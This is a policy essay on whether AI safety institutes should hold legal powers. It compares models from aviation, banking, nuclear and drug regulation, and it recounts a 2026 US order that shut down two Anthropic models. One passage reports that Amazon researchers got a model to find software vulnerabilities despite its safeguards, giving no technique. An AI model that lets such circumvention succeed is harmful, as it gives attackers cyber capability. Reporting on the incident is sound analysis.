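Aviation is good evidence for the second premise. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, began asking pilots to report their own mistakes. It soon decided that pilots would be more candid with another organisation, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for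 crimes or accidents. The scheme has since collected more than two million reports.

But a pilot who admits a mistake risks losing their own licence, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers who weigh what it discloses to anyone. Developers may also withhold information from an institute that has no power to punish them. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, where the safety institute could not have punished it.

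### What bank examiners learn

Bank supervision is a harder test of the second premise because examiners have extensive powers. In the United States, they can read almost any record a bank holds, they work permanently inside the largest banks, and lying to them is a crime. In return, the law keeps their findings confidential, so a bank may not publish even its own supervisory rating.

Costello, Granja and Weber found in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (2019) that banks under stricter regulators were more likely to have to correct the financial reports they file each quarter. This suggests that strict supervisors get better information than lenient ones, the opposite of what we would expect if punishment made companies secretive. But the law already required these figures, so the finding does not show whether bankers under strict regulators volunteer more or less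 information.

Companies can also mislead regulators that have the power to compel information. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012, and a Senate inquiry found that it had withheld information from its main supervisor about the growing losses. Several regulators then used their powers to reconstruct what had happened, and in 2013 the bank paid them about $920 million. An AI institute could do little more than complain if a developer misled it in the same way.

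An evaluator without legal powers learns more than a regulator only if companies would withhold more from a regulator than it could compel them to disclose. Banks apparently do not withhold that much. AI developers may, because their records have no standard format and few examiners would know what to ask for.

The candour argument is still a good reason to keep the people who talk to a company's engineers separate from the people who fine the company. NASA and the FAA divide the work this way. But the FAA kept its powers, so the precedent does not support having no regulator.

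### The argument for powers

The opposing argument also has two premises:

1. A company can withdraw voluntary access.
2. A finding that nobody has to act on may change nothing.
3. The institute should therefore have legal powers.

The delay in Britain's access to Mythos 5.1 largely settles the first premise, although a British law might not have prevented it.

The second premise is also true, as American railways show. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, began recommending systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress did not require the systems until 2008, after a crash in California had killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. This was an extreme case. By the board's own count, transport agencies and companies have adopted more than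 four-fifths of its recommendations.

AI developers also fix many of the flaws that institutes report to them. But repairing a filter is a small burden for a company compared with cancelling a launch, and it is hard to find a public case in which an institute's finding led to a cancellation. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to the American centre.

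Legal powers do not ensure action either. According to the Federal Reserve's review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Its supervisors had the information and authority to act, but they acted too slowly.

The two premises show that some body should be able to compel access and act on a finding, but not that it should be the body that runs the tests. The EU's AI Office has both jobs, but it has not yet publicly issued an order based on a test.

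### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States has already stopped two frontier models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

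| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter at 5.21 p.m.; Anthropic shuts off both models that evening |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A legal technology company sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; Fable 5 stays off |
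| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the American and British governments had both examined Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

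The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the trick made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking ability of Anthropic's more advanced model.

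Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company itself, and the government has not published its own evidence.

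### The lawyers' disagreement

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered every foreign national and did not specify a military-intelligence use. The second was a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

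Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The essay calls extending this to a chatbot "a considerable stretch", because the user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

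The government could answer that foreign laboratories use a model's replies to train rival models (distillation), so access does transfer some of the technology. The essay responds by comparing this to software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules still exclude finished programs from this kind of export.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, found the authority plausible on its face. Export law defines "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's answer could qualify if it helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the models and not their answers. Like the essay, Rozenshtein doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend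 the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the letter as an ordinary instrument but its breadth as unprecedented. The government withdrew the order a week after the first lawsuit, so the same dispute could arise again over another model.

### What the American centre's tests contributed

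The American centre had tested the model days before the shutdown, with little apparent influence on the decision. But according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the decision followed "our evaluation of the risks" and not a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of the centre, another part of the department.

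Kessler did not say what the centre had found. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the department shut off a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. But the centre may have reached that view only after 12 June, and Anthropic had an incentive to quote its most favourable words. A published report could have settled the matter, but in June White House officials told the centre to stop publishing reports.

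Kessler also testified that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because no review was required. The agencies that would normally examine an export licence, including the Pentagon, therefore had no formal chance to object. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was using the latest version of Mythos and lost access along with everyone else. A single day's consultation would probably have revealed that the agency was using the model.

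### How access returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government cleared around 100 organisations to use Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) took the continuing ban on Fable 5 as a sign that officials still distrusted the safeguards Anthropic had added for the general public. Four days later, the Commerce Department withdrew the whole order.

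In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access, staff to work beside them and computing power for their research.

These promises count somewhat against the candour argument, since the company offered to share more just after the state had used its power against it. But they are only commitments, and a more natural test is whether Amazon's researchers, or anyone else who finds a flaw, will report it next time. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with the centre if doing so can trigger enforcement. It suggests that the thresholds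 for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

The order also put pressure on other companies. OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners in late June at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

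The United States therefore has the power to stop a model, at least until a court rules otherwise, but it has no settled way of deciding when to do so. The government had published no threshold for action. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and it negotiated its way out in private. Other developers now know that the government may intervene, but not which findings would lead it to do so.

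The Atlantic Council proposes that BIS restrict a model only on a written finding from the centre. Congress would receive the evidence within 48 hours of an emergency order, which would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The requirement for a written finding would have forced the department to specify the danger in the Fable 5 case, but the 30-day limit would not have shortened that shutdown, which lasted 19 days.

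### Four designs

Other industries have divided testing and decision-making in several ways.

| Design | Precedent | Who tests | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support organisation | French nuclear safety until 2025 | A public expert body | A separate regulator | The state, with levies on operators |
| Accident investigator | US transport safety board | The board, after an accident | Transport agencies and companies | The state |
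| Licensing agency | Medicines | The company; the agency checks the data | The agency | The company, for the trials and through fees |
| Licensed private auditors | Financial audits; recent state AI laws | An auditor that the company hires | The company first, then whoever enforces the law | The company |

A **technical support organisation** is an expert body that runs tests for a regulator and advises it, but leaves the decisions to the regulator. France had a well-known one, the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN). Its engineers assessed reactors and published their opinions, and a separate authority decided what operators had to do. Because the opinions were public, outsiders could see when the authority departed from them.

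On 1 January 2025 France merged the two bodies, after the National Assembly had rejected an earlier attempt in 2023. The government wanted faster decisions as the country planned new reactors. Opponents, including many IRSN staff, feared that experts would adjust their advice to suit decisions their own organisation had to defend. The law that created the merged authority still requires it to keep its expert assessments separate from its decisions. It is too early to judge the result.

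Britain's institute could take this role with fairly little change. It could keep its testers and its working relationships and advise another body, which would issue the orders. The Atlantic Council's plan for the American centre and BIS follows the same pattern. However, a regulator without technical staff may not understand the institute's advice, and few countries could afford two teams with expertise in frontier models.

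**An accident investigator**, such as the NTSB, works after the event. It can subpoena evidence, and courts may not use its reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fear its conclusions. It cannot order anyone to adopt a recommendation, but the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to each one addressed to the department.

That last rule would be easy to copy. A law could require a developer to reply publicly to an institute's findings within a fixed time, without giving the institute power over the launch. An investigator would also suit the summer's incidents, in which officials in several countries struggled to establish what the agents had done. But an investigator offers much less protection against a first catastrophe, because it starts work only after an accident.

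**A licensing agency** gives the state the most control. A drug company, for example, pays for trials of its product and then pays the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million to review a full application. The FDA can inspect trial sites and reject weak data, and the company can't sell the drug until it has proved that the drug is safe and effective.

The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after it accepts the application for review. A frontier developer may replace its model in that time. Drug trials also measure agreed outcomes, such as survival, whereas evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. A licensing agency for AI would have to set thresholds before there is a scientific basis for them, and defend them against companies with a lot of money at stake.

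Licensed private auditors let the state oversee more without hiring all the experts itself. Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that use outside auditors for frontier developers. The White House Accord uses them too, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

The danger with auditors is that the companies they examine pay them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning tens of millions of dollars a year from the company, and both firms collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A safety institute could do a similar job for AI by licensing auditors, repeating a sample of their tests and removing those who miss too much. It would have power over auditors but not over developers, so it might keep the developers' trust.

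### Calls for a regulator in Britain

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its main concern was the risk to human rights, so the regulator would have to cover how people use AI across the economy as well as what frontier models can do. Two months later, the Commons business committee proposed that the institute advise a new regulator, a role closer to that of a technical support organisation.

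A single regulator would have been clearly responsible for an incident like the Medicare breach. It would also take over, or duplicate, work that the data and financial regulators already do with more knowledge of their fields. The business committee's narrower plan avoids most of that overlap but does less for people treated unfairly by an ordinary product.

Ministers have not accepted either plan and still rely on the existing regulators. Neither the information power they proposed for the cybersecurity bill nor the cabinet committee announced in December requires a developer to submit a model for testing. The government has therefore not kept Peter Kyle's November 2024 promise to make the testing agreements binding.

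### Bills in Washington

In June 2026 two members of the US House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft Great American AI Act built around private auditors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and open their records, staff and systems to it. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Transformer reports that the draft would have put the American centre in charge but would not have required developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

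The centre would need more money for such a job. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year. A House rule limited the increase in another bill to $20 million.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill would also have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. By November Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes,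 according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Two further proposals followed. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and published a draft two weeks later. In the same week, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a structure shared by these two bills and the revised FRONTIER Act, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation system and the government could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill goes furthest, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make the regulator a licensing agency like those for medicines.

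Senators have worked on other versions. In September the Republican leader John Thune and others discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, wants NIST to set standards, with continuous testing by government and outside groups. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that she had co-sponsored a bill for *voluntary* testing standards earlier in the year. Her framework leaves penalties to be decided later. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, campaign groups demanded at least enforceable standards written by government.

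Anthropic has drafted a bill that seems to be a response to the events of June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a plan in which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer. The government could block a model only if the model threatened, in the near future, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect against favouritism, but the threshold is so high that a regulator might have to wait until a model had done considerable harm before it could act. Anthropic would also be writing the limits on its own regulator.

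Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats will have 259 and 56 seats, so they would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The auditor bills probably have a better chance of winning those votes than a licensing agency, since Obernolte, a Republican, wrote one of them.

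### The case against any new regulator

People can accept that frontier models are dangerous and still oppose a regulator. The first reason is that a regulator would have to decide whether society is safer with a model on sale or off it, which nobody yet knows. Evaluators can report that a model completed three of ten attacks, but that result doesn't answer the question. Officials would also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a catastrophe they had allowed, while few people would notice the security flaws that a delayed model never found or the treatments it never helped discover. Critics of medicines regulation have made this argument for decades, with good evidence that slow approval has led to deaths.

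The second reason is foreign competition. A British or American regulator can delay models from companies in its own market, but it cannot recall open-weight models from China, which in July trailed the leading closed models by about four to seven months, according to the British institute's estimate. A delay would therefore affect defenders, who buy from law-abiding suppliers, more than attackers.

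The third concerns abuse of power, and the Fable 5 order is the opponents' best example. The government stopped two models from a company already in a public fight with the Pentagon, and the defence secretary celebrated. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A licensing agency would give the same administration a stronger legal basis for doing this again, and companies would have reason to seek political favour before each launch. Large companies could cope with that better than new ones.

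Opponents also say existing law is enough, because hacking is already a crime and injured people can sue. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

The claim about existing law is the weakest part of this case. Officials who wanted to stop a model in June had to use a rule about foreign military intelligence, and even Kessler expects the government to write more rules on frontier releases. The competition argument is stronger, but four to seven months can be valuable if companies use the time to repair their systems.

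The fear of abuse deserves the most weight. It is a strong objection to a licensing agency whose head the president can dismiss at will, and a weaker one to a law that requires published criteria, a written finding and a judge's approval. Refusing to legislate would not address it, because BIS would keep the power it claimed in June. A consistent opponent could ask Congress to restrict that power and create no new agency. Such a law would protect developers from another sudden order but leave them free to release a model that had failed a government test.
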